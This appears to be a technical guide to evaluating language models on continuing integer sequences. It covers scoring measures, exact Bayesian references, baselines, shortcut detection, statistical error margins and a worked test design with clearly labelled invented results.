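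An evaluator who has only the model's list can still tell an initial error from the errors it causes by checking each step against the rule. Since 89 + 143 = 232, model A's fourth answer follows correctly from a wrong earlier term. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this measure step accuracy. They gave models a list of words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so it did not have to find a rule.

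If step accuracy stays at p, the formula for digits also applies to steps, and the chance of a run without mistakes falls to half after about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. This is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Real models did worse than the formula predicts. For example, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step when answering without written reasoning, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns.

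Sinha and colleagues found out why by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. Accuracy on the 100th turn was somewhat below its initial level even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as they put more errors into the history. The added errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. For other models, a score measured by supplying the true earlier terms will overestimate how well they can continue a sequence from their own predictions.

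### Close in size but rarely exact

*IntSeqBERT* shows that two scores for the same model can differ widely. It describes a network trained on about 220,000 OEIS sequences with some terms hidden. For each hidden term, the network predicts the size, the sign and the remainders after division by every number from 2 to 101. A separate program then looks for an integer that fits these predictions.

*IntSeqBERT* reports 95.85% accuracy on magnitude and 19.09% exact accuracy on the next term. The magnitude score accepts any prediction within a factor of √10 (about 3.16), so if the correct term is 1,000, anything between about 316 and 3,162 counts. The paper distinguishes this score from exact match and uses it to check whether the program has a realistic range to search.

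The two scores also come from different tasks. The magnitude score covers terms hidden anywhere in a sequence, often with later terms visible, so the network can estimate a term's size from both sides. The exact score covers only the last term, with all the earlier ones shown. It falls steeply as the numbers grow:

| Size of the correct term | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | 68.34% |
| 100 to 100,000 | 20.82% |
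| 100,000 to 10²⁰ | 0.31% |
| 10²⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | 0.09% |

Remainders can determine a large number exactly, but only if they are all correct. A number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. If the second remainder is wrongly predicted as 4, the answer becomes 14. The network got only 50% of remainders right on average, so this method almost never worked for long numbers.

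The baselines make the results harder to interpret. The paper reports that exact accuracy is 7.4 times that of an ordinary network, which scored 2.59%, but that network could not represent numbers of 20,000 or more. A version of the new network without the remainders scored 11.75%, so the remainders gave a smaller but clear improvement. For magnitude, the paper compares only trained networks. Repeating the previous term would also come within a factor of 3.16 of the correct term for most slowly growing sequences, including nearly all the Fibonacci numbers, so a score near 96% may be less impressive than it sounds. The random split may also have divided related sequences, such as the Fibonacci and Lucas numbers, between the training and test sets.

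This kind of question is not easy for a general language model either. *NextTerm 440M*, the documentation for a small model that continues sequences, reports an exact score of 26% for Qwen3-14B on a different set of held-out OEIS sequences.

### Comparing probabilities with an exact answer

For most sequence questions, the exact probability of each continuation is unknown. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) built a test, F-ICL, for which a computer can calculate these probabilities. They defined a programming language, F, with five instructions that move along a tape of 0s and 1s, flip a bit, and start or end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions.

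The test has two scored tasks. In induction, the model receives up to eight inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. In continuation, the model receives the program's output one bit at a time and gives the probabilities that 0, 1 or the end of the output comes next.

Each program gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so short programs count for more. (For continuation, slow programs also lose weight.) After seeing some examples, the exact probability of an output s is

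P(s) = (total weight of the programs that fit the examples and output s) / (total weight of all programs that fit the examples).

Suppose three programs fit the examples. One has three instructions, takes 11 bits to encode and outputs 10. The other two have four instructions, take 13 bits each and output 01. The shorter program has four times the weight of either longer one, so the probability of 10 is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%, and the probability of 01 is 33%. If the next example rules out only the shorter program, the probability of 01 becomes 100%. This is Bayes' rule, with the program weights as the prior (the probabilities before any examples).

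Ozelim and Zenil measure the distance between the model's probabilities and these exact ones with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical probabilities to 1 bit. They convert the average distance D into a score with three fixed points. An exact match scores 1, the worst possible prediction scores 0, and a "keystroke reference" that gives 0, 1 and the end equal probability at every step scores 0.5. If the keystroke reference is at distance U and the worst prediction at distance W, the score is

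The score is ½ + ½ · (U − D) / U when D is at most U, and ½ · (W − D) / (W − U) when D is larger.

For example, if U is 0.19 and W is 0.90, a model at a distance of 0.095 scores 0.75 and one at 0.435 scores 0.33.

Models answered up to 92% of the induction queries correctly after eight examples, but 78 of the 81 runs with usable probabilities scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, answered 86% correctly and scored 0.33. Only gpt-oss-20b reached the keystroke reference, with a score of 0.51. A model can have high accuracy and a low score because accuracy depends only on its first choice. If the exact probabilities are 60% and 40%, a model that gives 99% and 1% still has the right first choice, even though its probabilities are wrong.

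Some other results don't depend on the score. Models answered an average of 62% of queries correctly after eight examples, while the exact method answered all of them correctly after only five. Of the wrong answers, 41% were copies of an output from one of the examples. Every task also had a twin with all the bits flipped. A model that had found the rule should always give the flipped answer on the twin, but the median model did so only 52% of the time.

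### What the F-ICL score depends on

The probabilities are exact only for the chosen prior. The prompt says that a fixed program produced the examples, but doesn't describe F, the weights or the length limit. A model could reason well and still score low because it assigns more probability to other kinds of program. As with any measure of simplicity, the choice of programming language also matters, especially for programs this short (at most about 38 bits before any penalty for running time). Ozelim and Zenil say the first control they intend to run is to tell the models how the test works.

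A score below 0.5 does not mean a model did worse than guessing. Ozelim and Zenil chose the tasks to vary in length and difficulty, so the tasks don't follow the prior. On the continuation task, the "exact" probabilities had an average log loss of 2.65 bits on the actual next bits, compared with 1.59 for the keystroke reference. Of 80 runs, 39 predicted the real outputs better than the exact probabilities did.

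On the continuation task, 89% of the distance comes from the probability that the output ends. No output in the test is shorter than three bits, but the reference gives an average probability of 37% to ending after one bit and 82% to ending after two, so a model that correctly expects more bits scores worse. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs were still below the keystroke reference, but by a smaller margin and in a very different order. These results support the general gap fairly well, but not the ranking of models.

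It is also unclear what counts as a good score. Two simple tables of average probabilities scored 0.60 and 0.73, but Ozelim and Zenil made both from the reference answers. Statistical predictors that didn't use those answers scored 0.41 and 0.45. Nobody has yet shown that any system can score well above 0.5 without access to the reference answers, so F-ICL is best used to study how models' probabilities differ from one stated prior.

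### Faults in reading probabilities

Ozelim and Zenil found several faults in the software that returned the probabilities, and most of these faults would affect any test that uses log loss.

The first came from using the wrong chat template, the formatting that software puts around a prompt. With it, one group of models gave nearly equal probabilities to 0, 1 and the end, so they appeared to match the keystroke reference almost exactly. With the right template, they were among the furthest from the exact probabilities. In a later experiment, a plain template raised four models' scores by up to 0.26, even though their answers became almost entirely wrong.

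Missing tokens caused the opposite problem. The software returned only the most probable tokens, and the harness gave all the others the same tiny probability. As a result, two of the three options had exactly equal probabilities on most questions in four runs. Two different models even received identical scores. Requesting more tokens fixed the problem for models that Ozelim and Zenil ran themselves, but companies limit how many tokens they return.

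Models also gave too much probability to the output ending before its first bit, which was impossible. The median model gave this a probability of 44%, and some gave it 99%. Ozelim and Zenil suspect that models confuse the end of the output with the end of a chat reply, though they didn't test this. Marking the end with "x" instead of a full stop also changed the results of four of five models by up to 0.24 bits.

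An evaluator can catch much of this with a few questions whose answers are obvious, such as what follows a long run of 0s. The probabilities of the allowed answers should add up to nearly 1, should not be exactly equal, and should roughly match how often the model gives each answer in repeated runs. These checks are impossible for many closed models because they don't return probabilities. Of the four leading companies Ozelim and Zenil tried in July 2026, only OpenAI still returned probabilities for its newest models, and only with reasoning turned off. Evaluators can instead estimate the probabilities of common answers by repeated sampling, but 100 runs are too few to estimate a probability of 0.1% reliably.

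### Baselines for a sequence test

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how simple methods do on the same questions. Five are worth running, all with the same prefixes and the same scorer as the models:

1. Repeat the last term.
2. Take differences repeatedly until they are constant, then extend them. This solves every polynomial if the prefix is long enough.
3. Fit a recurrence, as Ganeshan's learner does.
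4. Use a frequency table, which predicts from how often each value occurs and ignores the order of the terms.
5. Look up the prefix in the OEIS.

The table applies four of them to the first nine terms of three sequences:

| Baseline | 2, 5, 10, 17, 26, 37, 50, 65, 82 | 1, 4, 2, 3, 16, 35, 63, 139, 320 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last term | 82 | 320 | **4** |
| Constant differences | **101** | No answer | No answer |
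| Fitted recurrence | **101** | **690** | No answer |
| OEIS lookup | **101** | No match, if the writer screened it | **4** |

The correct answers are in bold. The third sequence counts the primes up to n, so repeating the last term is right whenever the next number isn't prime. This happens more often as n grows, so the first baseline is especially important in a test with many slow-growing sequences like this one. If a lookup succeeds on a supposedly new sequence, the screening failed.

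The frequency table is most useful for sequences with few possible values. For example, the prime indicator is 1 when n is prime and 0 otherwise. Near n = 1,000,000, a predictor that always predicts 0 is right about 93% of the time. Comparing log loss requires converting the table's counts to probabilities. One standard method adds ½ to each count, so after seven 0s and two 1s it gives 0 a probability of 7.5 / 10, or 75%.

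The overall score can hide how much a model adds to a baseline. Suppose a fitted recurrence solves 60 of 100 questions and a model solves 70, including 55 of those 60. The model solves only 15 of the 40 questions that the recurrence could not, and that result is better evidence of whether the model can do something new than its ten-point lead is.

### Networks that learn a shortcut

Standard baselines won't reveal every easy way to get a good score. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) investigates one such way using the Möbius function, μ(n). μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. For example, μ(12) = 0 because 4 divides 12, and μ(30) = −1 because 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. No known method computes μ(n) much faster than factoring n.

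Lowry-Duda trained small networks on numbers up to 10¹³. The networks received only each number's remainders after division by the first 100 primes, so that divisibility by squares would be hard to see. The simpler task was to say whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. Always answering yes scores about 60.8%, the share of numbers that are squarefree. The best network scored 70.6%, which might suggest that it had learned something about factoring.

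Lowry-Duda then gave a network only the remainders for 2 and 3. It scored 70.1%, nearly as much as with all 100 remainders. Nearly all of this apparent skill could come from whether n is even. Among odd numbers, 81.1% are squarefree, compared with only 40.5% of even numbers, so answering yes for odd numbers and no for even ones is right (81.1% + 59.5%) / 2 = 70.3% of the time.

The networks also failed at the harder part of the task, telling μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1, which supports the view that they had not learned to factor. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect this failure, at least for several common types of learning method.

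A similar shortcut may explain part of a more recent result. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) trained a model only on artificial sequences, then measured its log loss on sequences of 0s and 1s, where guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol. After a million symbols, the loss was still 1 bit on the digits of π but 0.28 on the prime indicator. The paper sensibly compared the 0.28 with a loss of 0.37 for a predictor that uses only how common primes are at each point.

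Stronger baselines are easy to calculate. Near n = 1,000,000, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. A predictor that uses this frequency and rules out even numbers has a loss of about 0.30 bits, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well lowers the loss to about 0.25. The model's loss of 0.28 falls between the two, so it may have learned little more than to rule out even numbers and some multiples of 3.

Researchers who train their own networks can use Lowry-Duda's method of removing inputs until the score falls. People who test language models that are already trained can balance the questions instead. If half of the odd numbers and half of the even numbers in a test are squarefree, guessing from whether n is even scores 50%, no better than chance.

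### Which score supports which claim

| Claim | Score | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The model can estimate how fast a sequence grows | Error in size | Repeat the last term |
| The model can predict the next term | Exact match on the next term | The best of the five baselines |
| The model can find a rule and apply it | Exact match on several terms, predicted from its own | Fitted recurrence |
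| The model found the rule but made slips | Predictions from the true terms, or each step checked against the rule | Constant differences and fitted recurrence |
| The model can continue reliably for a certain distance | Length of the correct run, over many questions | Fitted recurrence |
| The model's confidence is justified | Log loss | Frequency table with probabilities |
| The model's probabilities agree with a particular prior | Distance from exact probabilities, as in F-ICL | Several simple predictors that haven't seen the target |

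For most sequence tests, the main score should be exact match on several terms, since it is hard to get them all right with a wrong rule and the evaluator doesn't need access to probabilities. Marking each step in the same responses takes almost no extra work and shows how many failures were only arithmetic. Log loss is a useful addition for open models, or when the prefix leaves real doubt about the answer. The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing any results, because most models will look good on at least one of these scores.

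## Sizing the test, with a complete worked design

Even a perfectly marked score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

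| Score | Questions | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | 7.9 points | 60% to 90% |
| 75% | 200 | 3.1 points | 69% to 81% |
| 95% | 500 | 1.0 point | 93% to 97% |

The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% and 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for 30 right out of 30, although a model that fails 10% of such questions would get a perfect score about 4% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

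### Comparing two models

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n = 7.85 · V / d²,

where d is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the models' marks on one question. Near 50% correct, each model contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to V. If their results are independent, for example because each model answered its own random set of questions, V is 0.5. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 questions per model.

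Giving both models the same questions lowers V, because they tend to find the same questions hard. V is then roughly the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance for one model alone. Near 50%, that halves the number of questions:

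| Difference to detect | Independent results | Same questions, V = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |

With the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about 26 points.

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The example mistakenly sets V at 1/9, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. It also assumes that a model's result on each question never varies between runs, so a real test could easily need more. The number of questions needed depends on V and d, and a small pilot can estimate V.

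### Repeated tries

Asking each question K times changes the variance of one model's score to

(B + W/K) / n.

W is the noise from the model, which may succeed on one try at a question and fail on the next. B measures how much the model's success rate varies from question to question. More tries per question shrink only the W term. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Four tries per question then halve the variance you would get with one try, and even unlimited tries leave a third of it.

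Real tests can benefit much less from repeated runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, which left little noise to average away. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the margin of error by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The temperature was only 0.3, and a higher one would probably have made repeats more useful.

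Wang found that repeats help more in comparisons. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and most of what remains is usually noise from the models. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because they measured the error in one model's score and Wang measured the error in the difference between two models' scores.

A common mistake is to count every try at a problem as a new problem. Zhou and colleagues found that this made the margins of error for new problems about half as wide as they should be. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate. Balunovic and colleagues made the same simplification for MathArena, treating four tries at 130 problems as 520 independent answers, which gives GPT-5's 91.3% a stated margin of 2.4 points. If all four tries at each problem had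 agreed, the margin would be 4.9 points, so the correct margin for new problems is between 2.4 and 4.9 points.

The choice between more tries and more questions depends on what each costs. Zhou and colleagues show that the most efficient number of tries per question is √((W/B) × (cost of a question / cost of a response)). In their data W/B was about 0.28, so if writing and checking a question costs as much as 100 responses, the best number is about five. A program can generate sequence questions almost for free, so adding new sequences is usually better than adding tries. Two or three tries per question are still useful, because you can't measure how much a model's results vary from a single try.

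Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeats. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature 0, rates above 50% become 100% and rates below 50% become 0%. W disappears, but B triples to 1/4, which equals W + B for a single ordinary try.

### Variants of one rule

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. MGSM has 250 school word problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for MGSM was 1.9 times as large. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large.

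Sequences generated by one rule form a group in the same way. If each rule produces m sequences and results within a rule have a correlation of ρ, then n sequences carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with a correlation of 0.5, 300 sequences, five from each of 60 rules, carry about as much information as 100 independent sequences. An evaluator who can generate as many rules as needed should generate only one sequence from each.

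### How much scores move between runs

Small tests and single runs have produced results that did not hold up. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models with 20 random seeds, the numbers that set the software's random choices. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same model's score could vary by up to 15 points between seeds.

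They then re-ran several models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but over ten runs on AIME 2024, one OpenRS model averaged 28.9% and the model it started from averaged 28.7%. Some gains were real. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, reached 37.0%.

The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. Chance could explain much of that, because given the usual spread between runs, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would differ by roughly 3 to 6 points even on identical hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, which is sensible for comparing results on the same problems, but ten runs of AIME still cover only 30 problems.

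Newer studies found similar instability at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each setup 30 times and found about as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7. On one question-answering test, the best prompting method beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so running each method once could easily have led an evaluator to pick the worse one.

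A published score may also be high by luck. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) repeated one ARC-AGI-3 evaluation nine times with nothing changed, and the original score was 5 points above the average of all ten runs.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't measure the variation that comes from wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeating a question with rewording it. In 11 of 12 settings, rewording more often changed whether the answer was correct. Several tries at one wording will therefore overstate how reliable a model is for people who phrase the question differently.

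Some tests are more stable than this. *DERELAB* (2026) describes a generated reasoning test that gave very similar scores when the researchers redrew the questions 20 times, with 94% of the variation shared between draws. But that figure covers eight models together, and large differences between strong and weak models would make it high even if two models with similar scores often swapped ranks.

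An evaluator can measure the noise before comparing scores. *DecoyCount* (2026) ran every model three times in each condition, found a typical spread of 0.70 points, and treated gaps below 1.96 × √2 × 0.70, or about 1.9 points, as no difference. This threshold accounts only for variation between reruns of the same questions, so a claim about new questions needs a larger threshold.

### Humanity's First Exam

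A model with a high average score can still fail in ways that matter to someone who needs the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models each answered every question six times.

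The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The stricter main score estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this score the same five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

If a model answers a question correctly on c of its six tries, the estimated chance that four tries are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). This is 100% for six correct answers and 5/15, or 33%, for five. The group's score is the product of these estimates for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 answers lowers it from 100% to 33%.

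Some of the drop from the single-try score follows from multiplying probabilities. A model with 97.8% accuracy and independent errors would get 16 answers in a row right 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but did much better than 70%, because its errors fell on the same few questions each time. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four. Most of its shortfall came from questions it always got wrong, while across all 18 models such questions made up about half of the shortfall and the rest came from results that varied between runs.

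Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the 86% does not estimate everyday reliability. Errors in reading pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Only four of the 136 groups test pattern recognition, far too few to draw any conclusion about number sequences.

With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 70% to 67% on questions about pictures. This is another reason for a sequence test to report its reasoning setting.

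### Designing a sequence test

Suppose an evaluator wants to test this claim: "Given 18 terms of a new sequence, the model can find a recurrence of order 3 or 4 with constant whole-number coefficients and compute the next five terms without tools." The test has four kinds of question:

| Kind | Questions | How the evaluator makes them | Terms required by Ganeshan's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 200 | 100 rules of order 3 and 100 of order 4, one sequence from each | 9 or 11 |
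| Famous | 60 | Well-known OEIS sequences of order 3 or 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Ruleless | 40 | Random numbers with the same signs and lengths as the terms of a new sequence | |
| Deceptive | 20 | Repeating blocks of seven terms that begin by alternating | 17 |

The deceptive sequences need the most terms, so every question shows 18 terms. The 200 new sequences are enough to detect a 10-point difference between two models answering the same questions. The deceptive ones all follow the same recurrence and count as one group, so the evaluator reports them separately and leaves them out of the total.

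A program generates about 350 candidate new sequences. The evaluator removes any that fail the OEIS screening, fit a simpler recurrence or have terms longer than 12 digits. Each famous sequence has a matched new one. A solver confirms that no recurrence of order 7 or less fits any of the random lists. The evaluator keeps the questions private until the test is over.

The prompt describes the family of rules:

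> This sequence either follows a recurrence in which each term is a fixed whole-number combination of up to seven terms before it, or has no such rule. Give the next five terms, or say that there is no rule. End with a line that begins "ANSWER:", followed by five whole numbers separated by semicolons, or by NO RULE.
>
> 3, 1, 4, 3, 10, 12, 29, 43, 89, 146, 281, 484, 900, 1587, 2903, 5177, 9396, 16847

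Here each term is the previous term, plus twice the term two back, minus the term three back. The correct answer is 30462; 54760; 98837; 177895; 320809.

The model has no tools or web access, uses its highest reasoning setting and may write up to 64,000 tokens per response. With three tries at each of 320 questions, the test needs 960 responses. If they average 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, testing one model costs about $144. A pilot of 20 questions should show whether the token limit is high enough.

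The scorer reads only the answer line and requires every digit of all five terms to match. The main score is the share of new sequences that the model continues correctly. A program that fits recurrences should score 100% on this test, so a high score would show only that the model can do unaided what ordinary software can already do. An OEIS lookup should solve the 60 famous sequences and none of the new ones. A model that always answers "NO RULE" would get 40 out of 300 right, or 13%.

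### Constructed results

The results below are invented. They are averages over the three tries, and the evaluator has checked every mark by hand:

| Kind | Questions | Marked correct by the scorer | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 200 | 126 | 130 |
| Famous | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Ruleless | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 300 | 216 (72%) | 220 (73%) |

A headline might report the 72%. It splits up as follows:

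| Part of the score | Questions | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 169 | 56.3 |
| Recall | 15 | 5.0 |
| Recognising that there is no rule | 28 | 9.3 |
| Chance | 8 | 2.7 |
| Marking error | −4 | −1.3 |
| Headline score | 216 | 72.0 |

The model correctly continued 54 of the 60 famous sequences but only 39 of their 60 new counterparts, so recall probably accounts for about 15 correct answers, give or take about 9 (3 points of the headline score). Inference accounts for the other 39 correct answers on famous sequences and the 130 on new ones.

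The model also answered "NO RULE" on 52 of the 260 questions that had a rule, or 20%. If it had given that answer at the same rate on the 40 questions without a rule, it would have been right on 8 of them by chance. The marking error is the net effect of the scorer rejecting 7 correct answers and accepting 3 wrong ones.

On the new sequences, which test the claim, the model scored 130 out of 200, or 65%. It was right on all three tries for 108 sequences, on two tries for 24, on one for 18 and on none for 50. The margin of error, calculated from each question's average, is 5.9 points. With one try per question, the margin would have been 6.6 points. Treating the 600 tries as separate questions would have wrongly reduced it to 3.8 points.

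For a user who needs the right answer every time, the relevant figure is the 54% of new sequences that the model got right on all three tries. Checking each step against the rule might show that 14 of the average 70 failures per try were only arithmetic slips. The model would then have found the rule for 144 of the 200 sequences, or 72%.

Suppose a second model takes the same test. On the first try at the new sequences, the original model gets 130 right and the second gets 112, a difference of 9 points. The original model alone is right on 38 questions, and the second alone on 20. Comparing the models question by question gives a margin of 7.4 points, so the difference is probably real. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of 9.5 points, which is larger than the difference, so the evaluator would have missed it.

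### A reporting sheet

The evaluator can fill in most of this sheet before the first run and add the results afterwards.

| Item | Entry for the constructed test |
|---|---|
| Claim | Continues new sequences with recurrences of order 3 or 4, without tools |
| Model | Exact version, test date and training cutoff |
| Questions | 200 new, 60 famous, 40 ruleless and 20 deceptive, with 18 terms shown |
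| Independent groups | 200 rules for the main score |
| Screening | Date of the OEIS file, transformations checked and number of candidates removed |
| Prompt and settings | Full wording, temperature, reasoning setting and 64,000-token limit |
| Tools | None, and how the evaluator confirmed this |
| Tries | 3 per question |
| Main score | 65% of new sequences, ± 5.9 points |
| Consistency | 54% right on all three tries |
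| Other scores | Famous 90%, ruleless 90%, deceptive reported separately |
| "NO RULE" when there was a rule | 20% |
| Baselines | Fitted recurrence 100%, OEIS lookup 0% on new sequences |
| Marking | Scorer version, 7 correct answers rejected and 3 wrong ones accepted |
| Missing or unfinished responses | Number of each, all counted as wrong |
| Comparison with another model | 9 points ± 7.4, question by question |
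| Published material | Generator, questions, responses, marks and scorer code |
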